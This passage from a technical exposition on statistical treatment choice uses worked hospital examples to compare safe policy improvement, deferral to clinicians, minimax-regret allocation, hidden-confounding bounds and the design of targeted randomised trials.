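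Suppose the baseline gives a certain kind of patient drug A 60% of the time, drug B 30% and drug C 10%, and the log contains only four uses of C. With a threshold of 20 uses, the new policy still chooses C 10% of the time and chooses whichever of A and B looks better the other 90%.

Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 25 positions and four moves. They generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning sometimes produced very bad policies even from large datasets, while baseline bootstrapping almost always did better than the baseline. In a second set of random environments, when the baseline was poor and the datasets were small, the method was too cautious and ordinary learning did better. When the baseline was good, only the bootstrapping methods remained safe.

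They also prove that the new policy is unlikely to be worse than the baseline by more than a certain amount, but this amount can be too large to be useful. In the grid example, with a threshold of 20 and 95% confidence, the allowance for error is 128, even though no policy can score above 1. The evidence that the method is safe at such thresholds comes from the simulations. A variant that can reduce the use of rare actions, but not increase it, has no such guarantee but did better in most of their tests.

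Baseline bootstrapping requires a known baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that analysts can estimate the baseline from the data instead. However, in a grid experiment in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) found that estimating the baseline made the method's worst results considerably worse.

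Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their policy defer to the current decision maker. It changes a decision only if the log contains enough examples of the new action in that state and their average result was at least as good as the behaviour policy's. They call states with such an action *decision points*. Learning this policy therefore doesn't require knowing the behaviour policy, though evaluating it still requires either the behaviour policy or a trial run in which the algorithm's advice has no effect on care.

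The method's error allowance depends on the number of well-observed state-action pairs rather than the number of possible pairs. In the 25-position grid with the same threshold, it is at most about 12, which is much lower than 128 but still too large to be useful. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the method deferred more than 95% of the time. It was the only method in the comparison whose estimated value exceeded that of current practice, and clinicians could review the few changes it proposed.

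*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) uses probabilities instead of counts. It estimates the probability that acting now would be worse than deferring by more than a set margin, and defers if that probability exceeds a threshold. The comparison accounts for the option of deferring later, so the policy can hand over a case before it becomes critical.

None of these rules by itself protects against hidden confounding. In our example, each age group contains 250 treated patients, who recovered more often than the group as a whole. With a threshold of 50, the decision-point method would treat everyone, including the old patients.

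### Returning a set of treatments

With more than two treatments, the evidence may rule out some without identifying the best one. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a policy return a set of treatments from which the clinician chooses. With only two treatments, returning both is the same as abstaining.

One of their methods computes a confidence interval for the average outcome of each treatment, given the patient's chart. It keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. Suppose the intervals for three doses are 40–50%, 55–65% and 60–70%. The highest lower limit is 60%, so the method drops the first dose and returns the other two. If the intervals are valid, the returned set contains a best treatment with at least the chosen probability.

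The second method uses a policy-learning algorithm to label each patient with the treatment that appears best, then calibrates the sets on those labels. Since the labels may be wrong, it replaces some of them at random, which makes the sets larger. The amount of randomness needed for a guarantee depends on unknown quantities, so the analyst has to try several levels.

The value of a set of treatments depends on what the clinician chooses from it. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues calculate this value in two ways, assuming either that clinicians choose at random or that they choose among the remaining treatments in the same proportions as before. In a simulation with four treatments, two were equally good for some patients. For those patients, the interval method returned exactly the right pair 81% of the time with a suitable linear model, but only 31% with a random forest, which often returned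 larger sets.

They also applied the methods to 32,480 records of trauma patients, where the decision was whether to give a massive transfusion. The policy they selected deferred for 15% of test patients. But the estimated values of all the methods were close to that of the clinicians, so there was little evidence that the recommendations for the other 85% would improve survival.

Like Sawarni and colleagues, they assume no hidden confounding. A hospital could instead use intervals that also allow for hidden confounding up to a chosen Γ. In the two-group example at Γ = 2, the set for the young would contain only treatment, and the set for the old would contain both options.

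### Choosing subgroups after seeing the results

Searching for groups of patients in which the evidence is strong can produce convincing results by chance. Suppose the treatment does nothing and 60% of patients recover with or without it. If the hospital divides its 1,000 patients into ten equal groups, the estimated effect in each group has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The group with the highest estimate will appear to benefit by about 15 points on average. Raising Γ is a poor remedy because Γ describes hidden confounding, not the number of groups the hospital has tried.

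The lower bound of +2.6 points for the young is valid only if the hospital had already decided to test that group. If it would have accepted either age group, it has to correct for two tests, and the bound falls to +1.7 points. If it also tried splitting patients by sex, weight and smoking, it has to correct for eight groups, and the bound is barely above zero. With a fifth split, the bound is −0.2 points and the policy fails. The correction has to include every group the hospital would have been willing to select, even those it never reports.

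The hospital could instead use sample splitting, with half its records for finding the age split and the other half for testing the policy. The test half would contain about 250 young patients, and the expected lower bound at Γ = 2 would be +0.6 points. The hospital can then search as widely as it likes, provided it proposes only one policy for the test. Sawarni and colleagues use both safeguards, learning the abstentions on separate records and correcting for the number of bonuses.

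A policy can pass a test of the overall gain without benefiting every group. With 10,000 patients, treating everyone passes at Γ = 1.5, although old patients could lose 7.5 points. If the hospital wants to claim a benefit for each group whose treatment it changes, it needs a separate lower bound on each group's gain, corrected for the number of groups.

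## Whether abstaining is the right response to a wide interval

At Γ = 2, the gain from treating everyone is between −5 and +17.5 percentage points. The deployment test depends only on the lower end, so the hospital keeps current practice. It would do the same if the upper end were +1 or +25. Ignoring the upper end is a value judgment, and other reasonable criteria lead to different decisions for the same interval.

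The records are consistent with both a positive and a negative gain from treating everyone, so they don't show whether that would be better than current practice. Manski argues that in this situation nobody can claim that either option is optimal. A decision maker can only choose a criterion and argue that it is reasonable.

### Four answers from one interval

Suppose the gain g lies between L, which is negative, and U, which is positive. The hospital applies the new policy to a randomly chosen share s of patients and leaves the rest to their doctors, so the average gain is s · g. Abstaining means s = 0 and full deployment means s = 1.

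The worst-case criterion, or *maximin*, picks the share s that maximizes s · L. Since L is negative, that share is zero however large U is.

Under *minimax regret*, the hospital makes the choice with the smallest worst-case loss relative to what it would have chosen if it had known the gain. Abstaining forgoes at most U, and deploying loses at most −L. With a yes-or-no choice, the hospital therefore deploys if U > −L, which is when the midpoint of the interval is above zero. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) also derives this rule from a criterion that gives equal weight to the best and worst cases. In the example, the midpoint is +6.25 points, so the hospital would deploy.

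If the hospital can split its patients, its regret is (1 − s) · U when the gain is U and s · (−L) when the gain is L. Increasing s lowers the first amount and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

(1 − s) · U = s · (−L), which gives s = U / (U − L)

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) derives this share for a choice between a familiar treatment of known value and a new one whose value lies in an interval. At Γ = 2, the share is 17.5 / 22.5, or 78%.

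| Choice | Regret if the gain is −5 | Regret if the gain is +17.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Deploy for everyone | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| New policy for 78% | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The other 22% must go to their doctors. If the hospital withheld the drug from them instead, it would be using a different policy, and the formula would not apply.

A Bayesian assigns a probability to each possible gain and deploys if the expected gain is positive. If −5 and +17.5 were the only possibilities, the expected gain would be positive whenever +17.5 had a probability above 22%. If every value in the interval were equally likely, the expected gain would be +6.25 points. But a Bayesian who believed the doctors were very good at choosing whom to treat might expect a loss and abstain. Splitting patients never raises the expected gain above that of the better pure choice, so a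 Bayesian who considers only these patients has no reason to split them.

Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, argues for treating the choice between a status quo and an innovation as an allocation rather than a yes-or-no decision. Under minimax regret, the best allocation is always a split unless there are large fixed costs or ethical reasons to treat everyone alike. In the example, if introducing the new policy at any scale had a fixed cost equivalent to c points, the best split would give it to (U − c)/(U − L) of patients. Abstaining would have a smaller maximum regret than this split only if c were above 7.7 points, which would be a very large fixed cost.

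### How the answers change with Γ

The criteria also differ in how much they depend on Γ. The table gives the intervals for larger values of Γ, computed with the same method as before.

| Γ | Gain from treating everyone | Worst-case gain | Minimax regret, yes or no | Minimax regret, share given the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2.5 to +15 | Deploy | Deploy | 100% |
| 2 | −5 to +17.5 | Abstain | Deploy | 78% |
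| 3 | −13.3 to +20 | Abstain | Deploy | 60% |
| 10 | −21.5 to +23.5 | Abstain | Deploy | 52% |
| No limit | −25 to +25 | Abstain | Tie | 50% |

The worst-case rule's answer switches at the breakdown value of 1.67, so it can depend on a small difference in a number that nobody can determine from the records. In this example, the yes-or-no regret rule deploys at every finite Γ, just as an analysis that ignored hidden confounding would. The fractional rule instead lowers the share gradually as the assumed confounding grows.

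The hospital can also apply the criteria to each age group separately. At Γ = 2, treating all the young patients gains at least 7.5 points, so the hospital would treat them all under every criterion. Among the old, the gain from treating everyone is between −12.5 and +12.5 points. Under the worst-case criterion, the hospital leaves them to their doctors, while under the fractional rule it treats a random half and leaves the rest to their doctors. Treating all the young and a random half of the old still gains at least 0.6 points overall, because the young are sure to gain.

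### Choosing with a limited sample

So far we have treated the ends of the interval as exact, but the hospital estimates them from a sample, which makes the worst-case criterion even more restrictive. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that a decision maker who applies it before seeing the data will typically keep the status quo regardless of the data. Any rule that sometimes leads to deployment could do harm if the policy were bad but looked good in the sample. The hospital's confidence test avoids this result by accepting a 5% chance of error, but the worst-case criterion does not justify choosing 5%.

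Manski shows that expected regret equals the probability of making the wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss. At Γ = 1.5 with 1,000 patients, the policy passes the confidence test only 37% of the time if the true recovery rates are 70% and 50%. If Γ = 1.5 is large enough to cover the actual confounding, the true gain is between 2.5 and 15 points, so withholding the policy the other 63% of the time gives an expected regret of 1.6 to 9.5 points. A rule that deployed whenever the estimated midpoint was positive would almost always deploy here, but it would also deploy about half the time if the true midpoint were zero.

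Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give a complete minimax-regret solution for a simple case. The estimated midpoint m has a normal distribution with standard error σ, and the true gain is within a known distance k of the true midpoint. If k is at most 1.25σ, the decision maker should ignore the identification problem and deploy whenever m is positive. If k is larger, the share given the new policy is:

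s = (m + k\*) / (2k\*), or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1

Here k\* is the positive solution of k\* = k · [1 − 2Φ(−k\*/σ)], where Φ is the normal distribution function. It is always smaller than k, much smaller when k is just above 1.25σ and only slightly smaller when k is many times σ. In our example at Γ = 2, k is 11.25 points and σ is about 1.7, so k\* is practically equal to k and the share is again 78%. With fewer than about 36 patients, σ would be above 9 points and the rule would stop splitting. Less data leads to less hedging because a very noisy estimate already makes the decision partly random. The calculation is rough for such small samples because the width of the hospital's interval also depends on an estimated recovery rate.

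Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a Colombian education subsidy, for which the government later raised the minimum ability score. The data show the subsidy's effect on students near the old cutoff but not its effect on those further above it, so Qiu and Stoye assume a limit on how quickly the effect changes with the score. They try three limits, which they acknowledge are ad hoc. They estimate that raising the cutoff would lose about $6,400 per affected student. For an increase of 38 points and the loosest limit, the interval is about −$18,600 to +$5,900, and the rule raises the cutoff with probability 24%. For an increase of 8 points, the rule leaves the cutoff unchanged under all three limits.

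Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules minimize maximum regret when the interval is wide compared with the sampling error. One alternative to the rule above follows a smooth curve. It gives the new policy to 76% of patients at Γ = 2, nearly the same share as the rule above, but to only 97% at Γ = 1.5, where the whole estimated interval is above zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues favour the rule above because it splits patients for the narrowest range of estimates. With 1,000 patients, that rule gives everyone the new policy up to Γ = 1.67, whereas the confidence test supports deployment only up to 1.46.

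The answer also depends on how the decision maker measures regret. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), a decision maker who squares regret, so that large mistakes count more, should split however narrow the interval is. Theorists are still working out what happens in large samples. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) keeps ordinary regret by studying an identified interval that shrinks.

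### Reasons to favour current practice

A hospital that wants to favour current practice can choose how strongly to do so. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) describes a method from the economist Aleksey Tetenov that multiplies the regret from adopting a worse policy by a weight K. With a yes-or-no choice at Γ = 2, the hospital compares a weighted regret of 5K from adopting the new policy with a regret of 17.5 from keeping current practice. It abstains if K is above 3.5, which means it considers one recovery lost through the change worse than 3.5 recoveries forgone by keeping current practice. If it can split patients between the two policies, the share given the new one is 17.5/(17.5 + 5K), which is 50% at K = 3.5.

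One possible reason for such a weight is that many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A hospital that overrides its doctors is responsible for the harm to any patients who would otherwise have recovered.

Irreversible harm is another reason to keep current practice, but only if the change itself is hard to undo, because a death is irreversible under either policy. For example, doctors who no longer make a decision may lose the skill to make it. A hospital that couldn't go back would be risking five recoveries per hundred for all its future patients.

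Patients and staff may also trust an established practice. If a new policy fails publicly, they may reject a better one later. The recovery rate does not measure this loss, so the hospital should estimate it and include it in the decision margin.

Finally, the interval may be too narrow. Manski notes that decision theory covers only the possibilities the decision maker has listed. The hospital has measured the 60% recovery rate under current practice, so an unforeseen problem is more likely to affect the new policy. But raising Γ represents this concern poorly, because it increases both the possible loss and the possible gain. To reverse the yes-or-no regret decision at Γ = 2, the hospital would need a reason to lower the bottom of the interval by 12.5 points without changing the top. That could be realistic for a drug whose serious side effects appear after the records end, but is less likely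 for one that half the patients already receive.

### Reasons not to favour it

Putting the burden of proof on an innovation weighs the two kinds of error differently, and as with medical trials, Manski sees "no intrinsic reason" to do so. Suppose the hospital had always treated everyone and was considering letting doctors decide. If it had the same information about the difference between the two policies, the gain from changing would be between −17.5 and +5 points. Under the worst-case criterion, the hospital would keep treating everyone. Its choice would therefore depend on which policy it had adopted first.

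The worst-case criterion also keeps bad practices in place. Without assumptions about hidden confounding, a hospital that counts only recoveries and requires a positive lower bound on the gain before switching would keep its current practice even if only 20% of patients recovered. The hospital is responsible for continuing a practice as well as for changing it. If the true gain is 17.5 percentage points, abstaining means 175 fewer recoveries in every 1,000 patients.

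If a new policy is easy to reverse, the loss from wrongly abstaining may also last longer than the loss from wrongly deploying. A hospital that abstains collects more records of the same kind, so next year it will face much the same interval and make the same decision, and the loss could continue indefinitely. A hospital that deploys will observe the new policy's recovery rate directly. After 1,000 patients, it would probably notice a fall from 60% to 55% and could return to the old practice, having lost about 50 recoveries.

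A comparison with past patients could still mislead because the patients or their other care may have changed. The hospital can avoid this problem by comparing patients treated under the new policy with patients treated without it during the same period.

### A random split is also an experiment

If we randomly choose which patients receive the new policy, hidden confounding can't explain the difference between the two groups. With 1,000 new patients, 78% of them in one group, the standard error of the estimated gain would be about 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 for an even split. A standard error of 3.7 points is small enough to distinguish a loss of 5 points from a gain of 17.5.

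Manski proposes repeating the regret calculation as results arrive, which he calls *adaptive minimax regret*. In a hypothetical example, students in a school district complete an average of 2.7 years of high school within four years. A new summer programme could lead to any average from 0 to 4, so the district initially gives it to (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of students. After a year, 90% of the participants have completed their first year, so their eventual average must be between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group rises to 40%. Later results raise it to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the district learns that the programme's average is 3.1 years.

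Unlike a conventional trial, this method sets the share according to what is best for the current group under minimax regret, without giving these patients or students a worse allocation to help future ones. It also draws participants from the whole population the policy will affect, whereas trials often recruit volunteers. But the method does not work if one person's treatment affects everyone else's outcome. For example, a government could apply different carbon rules to different companies, but they would all share the resulting climate.

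### Whether a lottery is fair

If a lottery decides their care, two patients with identical charts have equal chances but may receive different treatment. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, distinguishes this equality before the draw from equality after it. Democracies usually require equal treatment after the draw, such as the same tax for people with the same income and deductions, but they also accept random tax audits, jury service and military draft lotteries.

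These examples give only limited support to the hospital's lottery. A tax office audits a random sample because it doesn't need to audit everyone, and an army may need only some of the eligible people, but our hospital could treat all its patients. Manski acknowledges that governments did not introduce these lotteries to cope with uncertainty about which policy was better.

Randomised trials are a closer comparison. Medical ethics permits them only under *clinical equipoise*, when existing knowledge does not establish that one treatment is superior. An interval from −5 to +17.5 points meets that condition, although some doctors may object that most of it favours the new policy. Even without the lottery, patients with similar charts receive different treatment. The doctors already treat half of these patients and not the others, although they may have good reasons that the charts do not record.

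The hospital could also make a single draw for everyone, with a 78% chance of deployment. All patients would then be under the same policy, and the expected regret would be unchanged. But the hospital would lose the comparison group, and if it deployed, the actual loss could be 5 points rather than 3.9.

Randomising may not protect patients in the way the theory suggests. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the advantage of randomising with a game of matching pennies. A player who always makes the same choice can lose every round to an opponent who anticipates it, while a player who chooses at random breaks even on average. The hospital has no such opponent, because the drug's effect does not change in response to its decision. Its reasons to split patients are therefore to limit the largest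 possible regret and to gain useful experimental data.

Opocher doubts that policymakers would allocate a policy to a whole population by lottery. In our example, deploying for everyone instead raises the largest regret only slightly, from 3.9 points to 5. The increase is larger when the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are with no limit on Γ. The largest regret is then 12.5 points if the hospital splits its patients evenly and 25 if it gives them all the same policy.

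## Deciding whether to randomise, and whom

At Γ = 2, the gain from treating everyone lies between −5 and +17.5 points, and another year of chart data would not narrow that interval. A year of randomised treatment could replace it with a point estimate whose error shrinks as patients accumulate. But trials cost money and take time, and some patients in them get the worse option. The hospital has to decide whether a trial is worth running and which patients to include.

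### Why a coin toss removes confounding

In the earlier example of a ward with robust and frail patients, doctors treated mostly robust ones. As a result, 70% of the treated patients in the log recovered, although only 60% would recover if everyone were treated. More charts from the same doctors would contain the same imbalance.

If the hospital assigns treatment by coin flip instead, frail and robust patients have the same chance of treatment, so half of the treated patients are robust, as in the whole ward. Their recovery rate is the correct 60%, and the hospital doesn't need to know who is frail or even that frailty matters. In the earlier notation, random assignment makes P(u | x, a) equal to P(u | x). Random assignment is why the Women's Health Initiative trial could contradict a larger observational study.

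Sävje (2021) stresses in *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* that randomisation helps only if investigators know the assignment process or can reconstruct it. Suppose doctors use one lottery that gives robust patients a 75% chance of treatment and another that gives frail patients a 25% chance, and nobody records which lottery each patient entered. Chance decides every treatment, yet the data look exactly like the confounded log. The hospital therefore has to record the probability with which it assigned each treatment.

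### Accept, reject or defer

Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, work out when a further trial is worth its cost. A decision maker has an unbiased estimate X₁ of a policy's gain, with standard error s₁. They can accept the policy, reject it, or pay c for a follow-up study with standard error s₂, after which they must accept or reject it.

They judge each rule by its largest expected regret, including the cost of any follow-up. The worst case is a gain of moderate size. If the true gain is close to zero, a wrong decision does little harm, and if it is far from zero, the first study will probably get the sign right. The best rule has a single threshold τ:

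Accept if X₁/s₁ ≥ τ

Reject if X₁/s₁ ≤ −τ

Defer if X₁/s₁ is between −τ and τ

After a follow-up, the decision maker averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and accepts the policy if the average is positive. The threshold depends only on the cost and precision of the follow-up relative to the first study.

| Cost of follow-up (c/s₁) | τ if the follow-up is equally precise | τ if the follow-up has no error |
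|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.88 | 5.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 2.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

When more data are very expensive, τ is zero and the decision depends only on the sign of the estimate. If a follow-up would be as precise as the original estimate, the conventional threshold of 1.96 is optimal only when the follow-up costs 0.15% of s₁, so in this framework the usual significance standard makes sense only when more data are almost free.

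The *A-value*, short for abstention value, is the lowest follow-up cost at which the rule gives an immediate decision. Deferring is right exactly when the follow-up costs less than the A-value, so readers can compare the A-value with their own estimate of the cost. The A-value rises with the p-value. For a given p-value, it is proportional to the standard error, because a less precise estimate leaves room for bigger mistakes.

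Suppose our hospital has already run a small trial, with about 190 patients under each policy. The estimated gain from treating everyone was 2.8 points, with a standard error of 5 points. For a gain of 0.56 standard errors, the table gives an A-value of 0.05 standard errors, or about 0.25 points. If the decision affects 10,000 future patients, that is 25 recoveries. The hospital should repeat the trial only if doing so would cost less than 25 recoveries are worth. Otherwise it should adopt the policy of treating everyone now, even though the two-sided p-value is 0.58. A follow-up with no error would be worth between 75 and 100 recoveries.

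Many hospitals would not adopt a treatment on such weak evidence. The rule does so because it gives equal weight to a recovery missed by withholding a better treatment and a recovery lost by adopting a worse one. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also give a version that weights the two errors differently.

### Forty-two cash-transfer programmes

Epanomeritakis and Viviano computed A-values for 42 evaluations of unconditional cash transfers to poor households. They measured welfare by household consumption and assumed a $10 million rollout, a year of benefits and a follow-up as precise as the original evaluation. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000. If a follow-up cost $500,000, only three of the programmes would justify one.

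The programme with the highest A-value, $6.8 million, was in Nepal. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, but the standard error was almost ten times the size of the estimate. Ranking by A-value can give a different order from ranking by p-value. The Bangladeshi estimate had a p-value of 0.28 and one of the Kenyan estimates had 0.38, so the Kenyan evidence was weaker by that measure. But the Bangladeshi estimate had a standard error ten times as large and a higher A-value, $198,000 compared with $30,000.

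These values depend on judging each programme by itself. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also tried an empirical Bayes method, which uses all 42 results to form an expectation about each programme. This method ranked the Nepalese programme close to last for follow-up, because programmes elsewhere mostly worked and another equally imprecise study in Nepal would probably not change the expectation based on them. Which answer to use depends on whether the other programmes are a good guide to the one in Nepal.

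A medical example uses data on 19,285 patients from a trial of aspirin after stroke, divided into eight groups by age and sex. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on survival included zero in every group. If a follow-up trial of 1,000 patients costs $42 million, the rule defers the decision for five groups and recommends aspirin immediately for the other three. For men aged 71–80, a further trial would be worth only $0.4 million.

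### When the first estimate comes from confounded records

The A-value assumes that the first estimate is unbiased, and the hospital cannot get an unbiased estimate from its logs. If it entered the naive gain of 10 points and the standard error of 1.5, the ratio would be above 6 and the A-value practically zero. Adding more charts would bring the A-value even closer to zero. A hospital following the formula would decide against a trial because the estimate is precise, even though all the serious doubt is about bias. Epanomeritakis and Viviano leave settings without unbiased estimates to future work, so a hospital should use the A-value only once it has some randomised data.

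Before that, the identified interval can be used to estimate roughly what a trial is worth. At Γ = 2, a hospital that must choose one policy for everyone has a maximum regret of 5 points. A trial that revealed the true gain would remove this regret, so under minimax regret it would be worth up to 500 recoveries among 10,000 future patients. If the hospital can split its patients between the policies, the maximum regret is 3.9 points and the trial is worth up to 390 recoveries. A real trial is worth less because it leaves some sampling error. At Γ = 1.5, a trial would be worth nothing for this decision, because the whole interval is above zero and no result consistent with that assumption would change the choice.

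### Randomising only patients who would go untreated

The obvious trial assigns half the patients to "treat everyone" and half to usual care. Doctors already treat half the patients under usual care, and those patients would get the same treatment in either arm, so including them adds noise without adding information about the difference between the arms.

Suppose the true gain from treating everyone is 5 points, which would raise the recovery rate from 60% to 65%. All of that gain comes from the half of patients who now go untreated, so treatment must raise their recovery rate by 10 points, from 50% to 60%.

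A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each arm for a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ and p₀ are the recovery rates in the two arms. The 1.645 comes from the error rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For the two designs, this gives:

Everyone: 6.18 · (0.65 · 0.35 + 0.60 · 0.40) / 0.05² ≈ 1,160

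Only those who would go untreated: 6.18 · (0.60 · 0.40 + 0.50 · 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 300

The difference doubles, so the trial needs about a quarter as many patients. To find them, the hospital has to ask doctors, before randomising, what they would do for each patient.

| | Treat everyone or usual care | Treat or not, only among patients who would go untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rates compared | 65% and 60% | 60% and 50% |
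| Patients per arm | 1,160 | 300 |
| Patients randomised | 2,320 | 600 |
| Patients whose doctors state an intention | None | 1,200 |

About half of patients would go untreated under the new policy, so the hospital has to screen 1,200 to randomise 600. The targeted trial's advantage grows when the new policy changes fewer decisions. If only a tenth of patients went untreated and treatment still helped them by 10 points, the overall gain from treating them would be 1 point. The usual trial would need almost 30,000 patients per arm. The targeted trial would still need 300 per arm, though the hospital would have to screen about 6,000 patients to find them.

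The gain for the whole hospital is the effect multiplied by the share of patients who would go untreated, which is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. This result doesn't depend on Γ, because the trial directly measures the one recovery rate that we couldn't get from the logs.

The logs do contain the recovery rate of untreated patients, so the hospital could even treat every eligible patient and compare them with the 500 untreated patients in the logs. It would then need to enrol only about 215 patients. But patients and other care may have changed since the hospital collected the logs. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of trials that borrow their control group from elsewhere, notes that researchers cannot test the assumptions behind such comparisons from the data, and recommends specifying sensitivity analyses in advance. Randomising 300 controls requires enrolling more patients but avoids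 relying on those assumptions.

### What doctors' intentions reveal

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) distinguishes the treatment that a doctor or patient wants from the one the patient receives. In ordinary practice the two are the same, so whatever shaped the intention also becomes a confounder. A trial assigns treatment at random, regardless of intention. If the hospital records the intended treatment before randomising, it can also see how patients in each intention group respond to a treatment the doctor would not have chosen.

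Forney and Bareinboim (2018), in *Counterfactual Randomization*, propose doing this for every patient, and show what information ordinary trials lose. In their invented example, two drugs each cure 70% of patients in a trial, but the better drug for a patient depends on two unrecorded factors, which influence two doctors' intentions in different ways. The best rule based on the first doctor's intention cures 70% of patients, and the best rule based on the second doctor's intention cures 72.5%. A rule that uses both cures 77.5%, because the two intentions together reveal the unrecorded factors.

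Our targeted trial can show whether to treat patients whom doctors leave untreated, but not whether doctors should stop treating some of the others. A hospital that suspects overtreatment would also have to randomise patients whose doctors want to give the drug, and withhold it from some of them.

The design also depends on doctors honestly reporting what they would have done. A doctor who wants a patient to have a chance of treatment, or who wants to keep a patient out of the lottery, may misreport this. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* warns that stated intentions may become unreliable when doctors repeatedly see decisions that contradict them. The hospital can check whether the share of patients whom doctors intend to leave untreated stays near a half, and whether patients in the untreated arm recover at close to the logged rate of 50%. A change in either might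 also reflect a change in patients, so these checks can suggest misreporting but can't prove it.

For decisions over time, the same paper suggests following the doctor until it is better to hand over to an algorithm. Doctors' choices take effect until then, so doctors have a reason to choose carefully. But the data this requires are rare. The paper's main example, a trial of back-pain treatments with 630 patients, assigned treatments twice, three months apart, and did not record what the doctors would have recommended.

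### Ethics and delay

A doctor may object that a lottery should not decide a patient's care. The targeted design meets part of this objection because nobody loses a treatment that their doctor would have given, but it exposes some patients to a drug their doctor would have withheld. At Γ = 2, between 40% and 85% of these patients would recover with treatment, compared with 50% without it. Treatment could therefore raise or lower the group's recovery rate, so the trial satisfies equipoise for patients in general.

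A doctor who has good reason to think the drug would harm a particular patient should be able to exclude that patient before randomisation. The trial then tests the policy "treat everyone except those whom doctors exclude", and the hospital should adopt that policy if the result is favourable. If doctors exclude most of the patients they would leave untreated, they are telling the hospital that the original candidate policy was a bad idea.

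The A-value leaves out the benefits forgone while waiting. Epanomeritakis and Viviano exclude them because they depend on the unknown effect, and consider this reasonable when the delay is short compared with the policy's lifetime. With 1,000 patients a year, the usual trial would take 2.3 years and the targeted one 1.2. If the true gain is 5 points, the hospital would lose 58 recoveries in the usual-care arm of the larger trial, or 30 in the untreated arm of the smaller one. Abstaining for the same periods would lose 116 or 60. Delay is therefore a reason to avoid a slow trial if the hospital would otherwise deploy at once, but a trial reduces the loss if the hospital would otherwise keep current practice and collect more charts.

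### Patients who refuse and patients who don't comply

According to *Patients' preferences within randomised trials*, a review of trials that recorded preferences, patients with strong preferences may refuse randomisation, and the results may then not apply to a wider population. Suppose a fifth of the eligible patients in our targeted trial refuse, half of those who refuse recover without treatment, and the participants benefit by 10 points. The trial doesn't show how the refusers would respond to treatment, so it could change their recovery rate by anywhere from −50 to +50 points. They are a tenth of all patients, so the gain from treating everyone is between −1 and +9 points.

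One solution is to give patients with strong preferences the treatment they want and randomise only the others. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) notes that this may attract people who would otherwise refuse, but that the estimated effect then applies only to people with mild preferences. The hospital can match its policy to the evidence by applying it only to patients like those who were randomised and leaving the rest to their doctors.

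Some patients will agree to join the trial and then not take the drug. The hospital should still compare patients by the group they were assigned to. Comparing those who took the drug with those who didn't would bring confounding back, since the patients who stop may be the sickest. If a fifth of the patients assigned to treatment don't take it and get no benefit, the difference between the groups falls from 10 points to 8, and the trial needs about 480 patients per arm. If patients would ignore the deployed policy just as often, 8 points is also the effect the hospital wants to estimate.

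With several treatments, patients who reject their assignment may switch to different alternatives, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) suggests first asking each person for their favourite treatment. If everyone who rejects an assignment takes their stated favourite, we can estimate the effect, among people who share a favourite, for those who would accept a different treatment if assigned it. That assumption needs checking, because a patient may also refuse every treatment.

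### Which patients still need a trial

The hospital can leave out of the trial any patients for whom the logs already support a decision. At Γ = 2, treating all the young patients gains at least 7.5 points, while treating all the old patients gains between −12.5 and +12.5. The trial could therefore include only old patients who would otherwise go untreated. Of these, 55% recover without treatment, and between 30% and 80% would recover with it.

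If the true effect is near either end of that range, about 45 patients per arm are enough. But if the naive estimate is right and treatment helps old patients by 5 points, the trial needs about 1,200 per arm. Only a quarter of patients are both old and untreated, so the hospital would have to screen about 9,600 patients, which would take almost ten years. A short trial that could detect a large benefit or a large harm is more sensible. If it misses a 5-point benefit in a quarter of patients, the hospital forgoes an average improvement of 1.25 points across all patients.

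This plan relies on Γ = 2 being large enough for the young. A hospital that doubts it should randomise some young patients too.

### Epistemic potency

Hospitals often have a choice of experiments, and it isn't always obvious which would help. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, measure what an experiment is certain to contribute. An experiment's *epistemic potency* is:

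Potency = width of the interval now − greatest width that any possible result could leave

With no limit on Γ, the interval for the gain from treating everyone is 50 points wide. An experiment that treats a random sample of patients would measure the policy's value and, ignoring sampling error, reduce the width to zero whatever the result, so its potency is 50 points. An experiment that withholds treatment from a random sample would measure how many treated patients would have recovered anyway. This gives no information about how untreated patients would respond to treatment, so the interval would stay 50 points wide and the experiment's potency is zero.

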